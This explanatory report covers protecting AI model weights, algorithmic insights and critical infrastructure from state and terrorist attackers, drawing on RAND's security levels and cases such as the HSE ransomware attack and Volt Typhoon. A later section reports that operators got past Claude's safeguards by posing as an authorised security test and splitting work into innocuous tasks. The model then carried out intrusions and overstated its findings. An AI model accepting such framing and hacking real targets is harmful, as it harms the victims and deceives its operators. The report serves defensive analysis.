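# Safeguards for AI systems and national cyber-infrastructure against state and terrorist attackers

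## What has to be protected, and what counts as a safeguard

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting computers, networks and data from unauthorized access, and of keeping services running during attacks. It covers office machines and the systems behind a country's critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water, health, telecommunications and government services whose failure would cause national harm. It now also covers artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which are valuable enough to steal and used widely enough to be worth sabotaging. The attackers of concern here are hostile states and terrorist groups, though criminals use many of the same methods.

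An assessment of whether all this is adequately protected is useful only if it specifies the asset, the attacker, and the kind of evidence it rests on. A company can be safe from a lone hacker but vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service, and it can guard its product well but its research notes badly. It can also pay for a safeguard every year and discover during an attack that it doesn't work.

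### Five things worth attacking

A model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are the most concentrated source of value for a thief. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a US research organisation, supplies much of the vocabulary in this field. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated running costs at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also escapes the maker's monitoring and can remove the model's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres. These theft risks don't apply to open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to run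 and alter.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the methods and know-how that produce a model's weights. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance, roughly a threefold gain each year. An insight may be a few lines of pseudocode, small enough to leak in a phone call, whereas weights can fill terabytes of storage. Stolen weights give the thief one working model at once, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

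AI software in use is a separate target because it has to be reachable to be useful. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* attributes the danger to the connections between a working model and outside networks. An attacker may prefer to alter the model rather than copy it, making it perform worse or misbehave when triggered. Thiergart worried in particular about covert sabotage that starts small and sets a developer back by months before anyone notices.

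Ordinary office and cloud networks, with their email, files, accounts and rented servers, also need protection, both for what they hold and because attackers often use them to reach other systems. The last category is operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and refrigeration. OT includes industrial controllers, the small computers that directly operate machines. An attacker who reaches one can cause physical damage that restoring a backup won't repair.

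These targets need different safeguards because theft, tampering and disruption are different harms. Encryption, for example, can stop an attacker from reading a file but not from deleting it.

### How an intrusion unfolds

Most intrusions pass through a few recognisable stages. The 2021 attack on Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), went through them in order. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, reconstructs the attack almost day by day.

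An intruder first needs a way in. On 16 March 2021, the attacker emailed a malicious Excel file to an employee of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), who opened it two days later. This gave the attacker access to one workstation, where the antivirus software hadn't been updated for more than a year.

One employee's machine gives an attacker little access, so the attacker next tries to gain the higher privileges of an administrator, who can install software, read other people's files and switch off protections. The HSE's attacker took over dozens of such accounts, including 26 that could administer a whole domain, a group of machines managed together.

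With those rights an intruder can move through the network. The attacker took over its first HSE server seven weeks later, on 7 May, and was inside seven hospitals by 12 May. The design of the national health network made this easy, because it had almost no segmentation, the division of a network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest.

The intended theft or disruption comes only after these stages. The attacker opened and copied files, and at one in the morning on 14 May ran ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owner cannot read them without a key. Investigators later found encrypted files on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations. Email and networked phones went down, and many clinicians went back to pen and paper. A state might stop before this stage and keep its access for a future war, which specialists call pre-positioning.

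Defenders can act at every stage. NIST (2024), the US standards institute, sorts their work into protecting, detecting, responding and recovering. It adds governing and identifying, two tasks that come before any attack. Governing settles who is responsible for what, and identifying means defenders know what systems they have and which matter most.

Preventive measures help most early in an attack. Software updates, staff training and phishing-resistant authentication (a login that a fake website cannot capture) make it harder for an attacker to get in. Giving each account only the access its user needs makes a stolen account less useful. Network segmentation helps later, by making it harder for an intruder who is already inside to move between systems.

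Detection matters most in the middle of an attack, while the intruder is doing unusual things on machines that somebody could be watching. *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, a leaflet from Highland Council in Scotland, warns that an attacker with full access is much harder to spot and remove. The HSE did get warnings in time. On 10 May one hospital noticed suspicious activity on a central server, but its security supplier replied that the risk was low because the antivirus tool had dealt with the threat. On 12 May another hospital told the HSE that an attack seemed to be coming from the HSE's own systems. HSE staff investigated the next day and concluded that the threat was coming from the hospital instead.

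The response is what people do with a warning. The hospital that raised the alarm on 12 May called in outside specialists, and so did Ireland's Department of Health. The department quickly installed software that monitors individual machines for hostile behaviour and can block it, which stopped the ransomware on most of its infrastructure. PwC thought a similar reaction at the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption. The HSE's response began only after the damage. It switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet, which shut the attacker out but also stopped everyone else's work.

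Recovery brings the service back. A month after the attack, the HSE had decrypted 47 percent of its servers, and by 21 September it had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

PwC judged that the HSE's attacker had used fairly simple, well-known techniques. A foreign intelligence service can use more people, take more time and rely on a state's legal cover, so a safeguard that stops criminals may hardly slow it. RAND's 2024 report therefore placed attackers on a scale of five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level (SL) to match each one. The scale below is somewhat shortened.

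| Class of operation | Roughly comparable to | Example | Matching level | One measure at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts | No weights on laptops or other local devices |
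| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | A well-resourced terrorist organisation | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders | A software interface that makes the weights hard to copy |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | A foreign intelligence agency on routine business | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
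| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few operations that a leading cyber power ranks highest | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The classes describe operations rather than groups, so a capable criminal gang belongs in OC2 when it attacks whoever is vulnerable and in OC3 when it spends months on one victim. OC3 also covers attackers as different as terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND grouped them together because defending against any of them takes a similar level of investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

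The promise weakens towards the top of the scale, from "can likely thwart" to "could plausibly be claimed to thwart", and in 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. Even the firmer promises cover most attacks, not all. A system that stopped 95 percent of operations of some class would still have about a 64 percent chance of being breached at least once in 20 independent attempts. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

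A security level is also different from the list of measures that RAND attached to it. A level is defined by whether attackers of a certain strength fail. The list is an estimate, drawn largely from interviews with 32 experts, of the least that this outcome requires, and RAND said it was not a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were sharply divided about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer that has implemented every measure on the SL4 list has therefore met a contested estimate, which has some value but doesn't establish that the developer can keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

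RAND designed the scale for protecting model weights from theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to algorithmic insights, with a separate set of levels because a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research methods at level 2. The classes of attacker also apply reasonably well to a hospital or a waterworks, but most of the listed measures, such as rules about who may copy the weights, do not.

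The OC levels are also hard to apply because they are defined in people, weeks and dollars. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND report, expects AI models to increasingly empower attackers with few resources. The definitions can still accommodate this because they classify an operation by what it is comparable to, so an amateur whose AI tools do the work of ten professionals is running an OC3 operation. But labels such as "amateur" and "syndicate" will become less useful for judging how strong an attack is likely to be, and a defender who chose SL2 because only small-time criminals seemed interested may need to reconsider.

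### Three questions for every safeguard

A level sets how strong a defence should be. Assessing whether a particular safeguard meets it involves checking whether the safeguard is specified, whether it is in place, and whether it has held against a stated adversary. NIST's glossary describes a similar process, *security control assessment*, in which an assessor checks whether the organisation has set up a control correctly, whether the control works as intended, and whether it produces the outcome that the security requirements call for.

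Specification is the easiest to check because it produces a document, such as a law, a standard or a company policy. Checking whether the safeguard is in place requires an inspection, which outsiders can seldom carry out. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading AI developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some far behind. This is an informed guess, since Thiergart helps lead an industry group working towards SL5, but Thiergart noted that nobody states the real position publicly.

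Only a realistic test or a real attack can show that a safeguard has held. The absence of known breaches is weak evidence. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43 percent of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, but the survey could count only what businesses had noticed and were willing to report. The absence of known breaches is even weaker evidence when the attackers are more capable. Several national security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they know about. Security requirements do not guarantee security either. US intelligence judged in 2023 that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. RAND concluded from this that the rules and resources for those sectors did not reliably produce security against foreign states.

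Suppose a hospital's policy requires a copy of all patient records every night. The safeguard is specified. An auditor finds the backup server running with last night's files on it, so the safeguard is also in place. But nobody has tried to rebuild the records system from those files on empty machines, so the staff don't know whether the copies are complete, which system has to be restored first, or whether the job would take two days or two months. And if an intruder with administrator rights can reach the backup server, they can use ransomware to encrypt the copies along with the originals. NIST advises keeping at least one frequently updated copy offline and testing that the data can be restored to the systems.

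The HSE resembled this imaginary hospital. The ransomware encrypted parts of its online backups, and staff made tape copies only periodically. The HSE had no rehearsed plan for losing everything at once and no full list of which systems to restore first. The Irish government refused to pay a ransom, but the attacker posted a working decryption key on 20 May, after staff had started restoring from backups. PwC concluded that without the key, some data would very probably have been lost for good and the rest would have taken considerably longer to recover.

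The HSE's backups were at least partly in place, but they failed as a safeguard. The attacker was a criminal who took eight weeks and used mostly common tools, which looks like OC2 or the lower end of OC3 on RAND's later scale. An attacker who wanted to destroy the data rather than sell it back would have had no decryption key to hand over.

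## Judging the threat from states

Few organisations can afford to defend themselves against every government, so an assessor has to decide which ones to plan for. The most capable attackers are major powers. A Western assessor would list China and Russia first. An Iranian assessor would put the United States near the top, with some reason, since researchers widely attribute Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges discovered in 2010, to the United States and Israel. The phrase "rogue state" is little help in making this judgement, because it is a political label that has no bearing on how skilled a government's hackers are. US officials popularised it in the 1990s for countries such as Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, and later revived it.

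### Aim, capability and record

A state chooses its targets according to its aim. A government that wants secrets targets those who hold them, such as ministries, defence firms, telephone companies and AI developers, and hopes that nobody notices. A government preparing for war may break into a waterworks that holds no secrets, so that it can later cause disruption that people will feel. A government that wants money steals from places where large sums are poorly guarded, which in recent years have often been cryptocurrency exchanges. A regional power company should therefore worry more about sabotage than about spying, while an AI developer has to think about spying first.

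Capability is hard to apply as a measure of threat because a strong agency doesn't use its full strength on every target. In July 2026 the United States and a dozen allied countries warned that Centre 16, the signals intelligence arm of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), was scanning the internet for devices with default or weak passwords, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. A strong password defeats that method even when a state agency uses it. Such scanning is closer to OC2 than to OC5 on RAND's scale, so the assessor has to estimate how much effort a state would put into attacking a particular target.

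A state's past attacks show what it is willing to do, though a state with few known attacks may just be good at hiding them. Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a June 2026 lecture that hostile states were behind three-quarters of attacks on British critical infrastructure (RUSI, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). For most firms, however, ransomware remains the most common threat, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm' Driven by Tech Advances*, so a power station and a furniture maker should plan for different attackers, even if they are in the same town.

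### China: spying, and preparing for a crisis

The best-known case of pre-positioning is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI warned, together with allied governments, that the group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. It had kept its access to some of them for at least five years, though nobody has publicly shown it switching anything off. The agencies inferred that the group was pre-positioning from its choice of victims, which made little sense for ordinary espionage, and from its access, which would help it cross from office networks to the machines that run physical equipment.

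Inside a victim's network, the group mostly avoids malware. It logs in with stolen accounts and uses the administration tools already on the machines, so antivirus software has little to detect. It also routed its traffic through hundreds of hijacked home and small-office routers in the United States until the FBI, with a court's permission, removed the malware from them in an operation announced in January 2024.

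China's national computer virus centre responded that year that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group and accused US agencies of inventing the state connection. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting the intrusions at a private meeting in December 2024, and had tied them to American support for Taiwan. If that account is right, US power and water companies should expect the intruders' access to matter most in a crisis over Taiwan.

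Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into telephone companies to gather information about people. US officials confirmed in November 2024 that it had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some of the information that police had requested from carriers under court orders. By August 2025 the FBI said the group had hit at least 200 American organisations and victims in 80 countries. That month agencies from 13 countries linked the activity to three Chinese technology companies that supply China's security services. The agencies had seen the intruders use only known flaws, not zero-days (flaws the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed), so prompt repairs would have closed at least some of their routes in. China denies hacking foreign networks and accuses the United States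 of doing so.

### Russia: an attack on heat and power in midwinter

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson because the attackers, who used data-wiping malware, wanted only to destroy. Help Net Security's *EU and UK blacklist Russia's cyber operators over efforts to destabilize Europe* (2026) confirms that the attacks did not interrupt the supply of electricity or heat.

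In August 2026 CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that attackers had also targeted a second heat and power plant that December. An investigation of more than three months found that they had used a route its staff had never seen before. The route involved a private APN, a mobile-network connection reserved for one customer's devices. An operator who had studied only the January report would have had no reason to check it.

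On 13 July 2026 the UK and EU governments jointly blamed Centre 16. In its announcement, *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, the UK government said that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska gives a similar figure for customers who receive heat. The two figures may describe the same plant, since a combined heat and power plant produces both, but they measure different losses.

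The sanctions also show why it is hard to plan for "the Russian state" as a single attacker. In the EEAS statement *Cyber / Russia*, the European Union described a mixture of intelligence services, criminals, self-proclaimed hacktivists and private companies. The British government said that Russian spies had used passwords captured by Lumma Stealer, a criminal program that had infected at least 2,100 victims in the UK within six months. A state operation can therefore start with an employee's infected home computer, even if the criminal who infected it did not know that a state would want the password.

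The Kremlin has repeatedly denied conducting offensive cyber operations. President Vladimir Putin said in June 2026 that the European allegations were baseless and served to justify Europe's own "aggressive plans", as The Record reported.

### Iran and North Korea: smaller budgets, real damage

Iran has used cyberattacks both to spy and to destroy data. DomainTools, a security company, analysed leaked internal files from an Iranian group called APT35. It found lists of diplomatic, government and commercial email servers to target in Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Lebanon, Kuwait and Korea, with operators' notes on which attempts had worked. The most serious attack that officials have attributed to Iran hit Albania's government in July 2022, encrypting and wiping data and taking public services offline. US investigators found that the intruders had been inside for about 14 months. Albania cut diplomatic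 relations with Iran in response, and the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Tehran denied responsibility. Iran-linked hackers have also attacked industrial controllers in American water systems. In March 2026, the EU sanctioned three Chinese and Iranian companies over cyberattacks on its members and partners, according to Help Net Security.

North Korea spies too. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* covers leaked files that included digital keys South Korean officials use to prove their identity to government systems. But unlike most capable attackers, North Korea also steals money on a large scale. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within a week. The thieves used a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through a supplier it trusts.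 They compromised a supplier of wallet software and altered what Bybit's staff saw on screen, so that the staff approved the transfer themselves.

In the other North Korean method, skilled programmers apply for remote jobs under stolen or borrowed identities. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, so that the worker can log in from abroad and appear to be local. In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states and said that such workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies. Most of them want the salary, which goes to the North Korean government, but in one of the cases a worker gained access to export-controlled data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment. A firewall won't stop someone using an account that the employer issued, so the relevant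 safeguards are identity checks in hiring and tight limits on what a new employee can reach. North Korea rejects such accusations, and in 2019 it said a United Nations estimate that it had stolen up to $2 billion was a fabrication.

### When AI does most of the work

As far as anyone has shown, people did the hacking in all these cases. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed a different kind of campaign, which it had detected in mid-September. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

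People chose the targets and connected Claude to mostly ordinary, freely available hacking tools. They divided the job into small tasks that looked harmless individually, and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm on an authorised test. Claude then mapped the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, tried them out, collected passwords, used those to get further in, and sorted the stolen data by value. Human operators stepped in at a few points, for instance to approve removing data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The Congressional Research Service, in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), called this the first documented AI-orchestrated cyberattack, and noted that some researchers doubted how autonomous and how successful it was.

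Anthropic itself reported that only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It also said that Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. The percentage of the work that Claude did is an unreliable measure of its autonomy, because choosing a victim may take one person ten minutes and still matter more than a thousand automated scans. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let them check the story or look for the same intruder elsewhere. Anthropic also has some commercial interest in the threat, because it sells AI to defenders. None of this makes the report false. Only Anthropic could see the group's conversations with its model, and it admitted failings that it might have left out. China denied involvement.

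A second campaign, in which AI agents broke into government systems in Taiwan over four days in early July 2026, left more evidence for others to examine. The closest to an official account is the Ministry of Digital Affairs' statement of 13 August, reported in Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The ministry confirmed that its monitors had detected attacks in July and that the attackers had combined conventional hacking with AI agents such as OpenClaw. It said the attacks clearly came from overseas but did not name a country, and that the affected agencies had completed their response.

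Most of the detail comes from Dream, an Israeli security company that recovered 1,395 working files from the attackers. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises Dream's findings. Up to eight agents worked in parallel through 12 waves of attack. They compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. When one route failed, the agents searched public vulnerability databases and security research for another, scored the options by their chance of success, and had separate agents recheck the results. The weaknesses were basic, such as a user database that required no login and passwords that anyone could derive from staff numbers. Dream found no use of undisclosed flaws. As with GTG-1002, the operators got past the model's safeguards by presenting the attack as an authorised test.

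Accounts differ on how far the agents got. Lagonsin wrote that the operation "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. According to the Reuters report that The Straits Times published as *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*, the agents scanned the nuclear safety agency for vulnerabilities, which is far short of controlling anything there. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

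The timing is worrying in either version. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* dates the intrusion to 1–4 July, and Taiwan's cybersecurity institute began issuing alerts on 20 July. If both dates are right, the warnings went out 16 days after the agents had finished. Tenable, which sells security software, prefers "near-autonomous" to "autonomous" because people picked the target, set the goals and assembled the agentic offensive framework, the software that lets an AI model carry out several stages of an intrusion with little direction. It also judged that the agents used familiar techniques, only faster. That judgement fits the evidence well, and it means that an old safeguard such as a strong login would have stopped some of these attacks.

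### What attribution rests on

Attribution, or identifying who carried out an attack, starts with technical clues. Investigators compare the malware with earlier samples, trace the servers and addresses behind the intrusion, and study the operators' language and habits. They also ask who would want to target the victim. Governments can add intercepted communications or information from human sources, which they rarely publish. Publicly accusing another state is then a political decision, and a government may wait months or never do it.

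Competent investigators can disagree about who is behind an attack, as they did in the Polish case. ESET (2026), a Slovak security company, blamed Sandworm, a group linked to Russia's military intelligence, with medium confidence, because the data-wiping malware strongly resembled Sandworm's earlier work. It kept to medium confidence in its later analysis, although it had high confidence that Sandworm was behind a similar attack in Ukraine. CERT Polska traced the servers instead and blamed a cluster connected to the FSB's Centre 16. That cluster has many names, which adds to the confusion. The Hacker News (2026) listed Static Tundra, Berserk Bear, Dragonfly, Energetic Bear and Ghost Blizzard, among others. The British and EU governments sided with CERT Polska in July. Both attributions blamed the Russian state, and an energy company would protect itself in much the same way against either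 group. The difference mattered more for the sanctions, because governments have to name the people or organisations they sanction.

The evidence is thinner for Taiwan. The operators wrote to each other in Simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China, while the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan. Dream thought the operators were probably connected to China but did not accuse any government or known group. Tenable pointed out that only Dream had published an analysis of the files. It thought the attacker was most likely a contractor or patriotic hacker close to the state, with a state operation almost as likely. It also considered a false flag, in which an attacker plants clues to incriminate someone else. China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond to Reuters.

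Malware comparison worked for ESET because groups tend to reuse their own code. The Taiwan attackers, however, built their framework from OpenClaw and Hermes, two agent programs that anyone can download. Tenable found that unrelated attackers who use the same free tools look alike, so malware comparison is likely to become less useful for identifying attackers as such tools spread.

Denials are weak evidence of innocence, since a guilty government would issue them too. Public accusations also deserve some scrutiny when the proof is secret. An assessor can note who made the attribution, how confident they were, and whether anyone reached the same conclusion from different evidence. By these criteria, the FSB finding is fairly well supported, while any claim that Beijing ordered the Taiwan campaign is poorly supported.

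### Official forecasts to 2028

In November 2026, the NCSC forecast that Russia and China were highly likely to use AI more routinely in their cyber operations by 2028, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. The NCSC also considers it highly likely that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure in that period. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80 to 90 percent. A summary by the industry body techUK, *NCSC Annual Review*, uses only "likely" for the ransomware forecast, which would mean 55 to 75 percent on the same scale, so planners should take the wording from the NCSC itself.

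Part of the forecast is already happening. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reported that the NCSC has observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open-source models for intelligence work instead of building their own. Horne expects a possibly unprecedented rise in incidents within months because attackers can now find old, tolerated weaknesses at scale.

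In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, US intelligence agencies ranked China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government, business and infrastructure networks, citing Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. They credited Russia with advanced capabilities and repeated success against sensitive targets, described Iran as increasingly expert and willing to be aggressive, and stressed North Korea's thefts of cryptocurrency. The assessment is still a reasonable guide to states' aims, but it predates GTG-1002 and the Taiwan campaign, so it is less reliable about how much skill each aim now requires.

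Britain's NCSC had earlier forecast that, up to 2027, only highly capable states would be able to make full use of AI in advanced operations, and that most other groups would repurpose commercial and open-source models. The second prediction has held up. The Taiwan attackers repurposed such models, and that was enough to get into a government's systems. In late July 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks described an unrelated Chinese-speaking hacker, apparently working alone in Zhuhai, who used one of the same agent programs. Tenable judged that this hacker had built tools comparable to those used against Taiwan.

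## Judging the threat from terrorist groups

Far fewer hackers are known to work for terrorist groups than for states, and their record is short. Assessing that record requires separating attacks from terrorists' other uses of computers, which are far more common. *Cyber Capabilities of Terrorist Organizations*, a paper from Bulgaria's Rakovski military academy, distinguishes enabling, disruptive and destructive capabilities. Enabling capabilities, such as encrypted messaging and propaganda, help a group run itself, and the paper finds that terrorists use the internet mainly for these.

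Terrorist groups' use of AI has so far fitted the same pattern. In February 2026 the UN's acting counter-terrorism chief, Alexandre Zouev, said that the groups were using it particularly for radicalisation and recruitment, and were deliberately targeting children, according to UN News (2026). Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) describes deepfakes, recruitment chatbots and the use of AI to research attacks. Groups also raise and move money in cryptocurrency. These activities concern the police and social media companies, but the network defences of a hospital or power company cannot prevent them.

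### Two cases from 2015

In June 2015 Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, gained administrator access to a server that hosted an American company's website and held personal data on tens of thousands of people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ISIL-Linked Hacker Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. He selected about 1,300 military and government personnel and sent their details to Junaid Hussain, an Islamic State recruiter. Hussain posted the details on Twitter that August as a hit list, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hacker who gave military info to ISIS gets 20 years in prison*. Ferizi, who was 20 at sentencing, was the first person a US court convicted of both hacking and terrorism charges, Federal Times (2016) reported.

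The break-in was ordinary data theft, probably no higher than OC2 on RAND's scale. It was dangerous because the company held the details of people whom Islamic State wanted to threaten, though it had little reason to think of itself as a terrorist target.

The other case, in April 2015, looked much more serious. The French international broadcaster TV5Monde went off the air, and jihadist messages appeared on its website and social media accounts. A "Cyber Caliphate" claimed the attack in the name of Islamic State. DW reported an outage of about 18 hours, though another account put it at three. The claim was easy to believe because Islamist gunmen had killed staff of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris three months earlier.

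The claim that jihadists attacked TV5Monde was false. The attackers had studied the station's broadcasting systems for several months and written malware specially for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TVMonde Attack Linked to Russian Hackers, Not ISIS*. French authorities warned the station's head, Yves Bigot, that the jihadist posts were meant to mislead, and traced the attack to APT28, a Russian group. The French Foreign Ministry officially accused Russian military intelligence ten years after the attack, in *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025). The best-known act of destructive "cyberterrorism" was therefore a state attack, and anyone who still counts it as jihadist will overestimate what jihadists can do.

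### What officials found in 2025 and 2026

The UN team that monitors sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda found that both were still trying to build cyber capabilities in the second half of 2025, partly by appealing to experts to join them. Both groups probably have few hackers if they need to recruit this way. The team also found greater proficiency with AI, mainly in propaganda, but no "step change" in capability (UN Security Council, *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, 2026).

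The team did note one possible gain for al-Qaeda. In August 2025 a hacker group called the Cyber Jihad Movement pledged allegiance to al-Qaeda's de facto leader. *Al-Qaeda's Cyber Jihad Movement* (Alexe, 2026) reports that the group mounts distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, against US institutions and European governments. These attacks disrupt a site but don't destroy it, and it normally comes back when the flood ends. That September the group announced "calculated and systematic" cyberattacks but named no targets or methods, according to HSToday's *Cyber Group Loyal to Al-Qaeda Announces 'Cyber Jihad' Targeting Governments Worldwide*.

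Europol counted 45 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in the European Union for 2025. They included 15 stabbings, 11 bombings, seven arson attacks, five shootings, two cases of property damage and one vehicle attack. None was listed as a cyberattack, though member states did not specify the method in the other four cases. The count also depends on what each country classifies as terrorism, so if a jihadist sympathiser flooded a website with traffic, the attack might appear only in crime statistics.

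US intelligence agencies judged in their 2026 threat assessment that lone attackers were the most likely terrorist threat to the United States, and that Islamic State and al-Qaeda had lost much of their ability to carry out complex attacks. UN officials briefing the Security Council in August 2026 singled out Islamic State's use of AI, encrypted communications, cryptocurrency and drones, according to the United Nations' *Strong International Cooperation, Concrete Action Key to Defeat Da’esh’s Expansive, Adaptive Network* (2026).

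As of early December 2026, no terrorist group acting without a state has been publicly documented carrying out a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, though some victims may have kept quiet and a failed attempt can look like ordinary crime. Hamas may have come closest. In November 2024 Check Point, an Israeli security company, reported that hackers it linked to Hamas had emailed data-wiping malware to Israeli organisations, including hospitals and municipalities. The attempt is not publicly known to have cut off any essential service, but it shows that at least one such group has the intent and some of the means.

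### Why the threat might stay small

Terrorist groups are cautious about technology. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from a Washington think tank, says this is because a new kind of bomb that doesn't go off wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, while testing it first gives the police more chances to notice. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argue in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, that terrorists prefer things that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Their example is a Swiss pocket timer that reminded motorists to return to their parking meters, which the Provisional IRA used in its bombs.

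Hacking a power company compares badly by these standards. It takes skills that few members have. The intruder may get into the office network but never reach the machines that control the power supply. Even if the attack causes an outage, engineers may fix it within the hour and the public may take it for a technical fault, whereas people immediately recognize a stabbing as an attack.

The UN team's findings from the Sahel support this argument. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate there, reportedly received a ransom of about $50 million for one hostage in 2025, five times the budget that RAND assigns to a routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency. Yet when JNIM wanted to cut off fuel to Mali's capital, Bamako, it sent fighters to the highways and destroyed hundreds of tankers. A lack of money was evidently not what kept it from hacking. Islamic State's Afghan branch reportedly lost control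 of about $100,000 in cryptocurrency because it couldn't open the digital wallets of arrested members, which shows how little technical skill a terrorist group can have.

Terrorist groups' caution about new technology can fade. Islamic State's West African branch carried out seven drone attacks between January and October 2025, compared with one in 2024. Drones had become cheap and had proved effective in wars elsewhere. If hacking becomes as easy to buy and as visibly effective, the same groups could adopt it for the same reasons.

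### Why it might grow

The opposing argument is that AI is removing the shortage of skill. According to CSIS, one of AI's greatest benefits to terrorists is that it lets people with little training do what used to require experts. CSIS still expects low-level attackers to become only modestly more competent, because untrained people often fail under stress and a chatbot can't supply trust, organisation or experience.

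Those limits matter less for hacking than for bombs. A model can explain how to make a weapon, but somebody still has to obtain and handle the materials. A network intrusion happens entirely on computers, so an AI agent can carry out much of it. The operators in the GTG-1002 and Taiwan campaigns left most of the technical work to agents, and agentic offensive frameworks such as ARTEX further reduce the skill needed. The CTC Sentinel article appeared in May 2026, before the Taiwan campaign. Its doubts about AI-invented attack methods don't weaken this point, because the Taiwan agents got in through familiar weaknesses.

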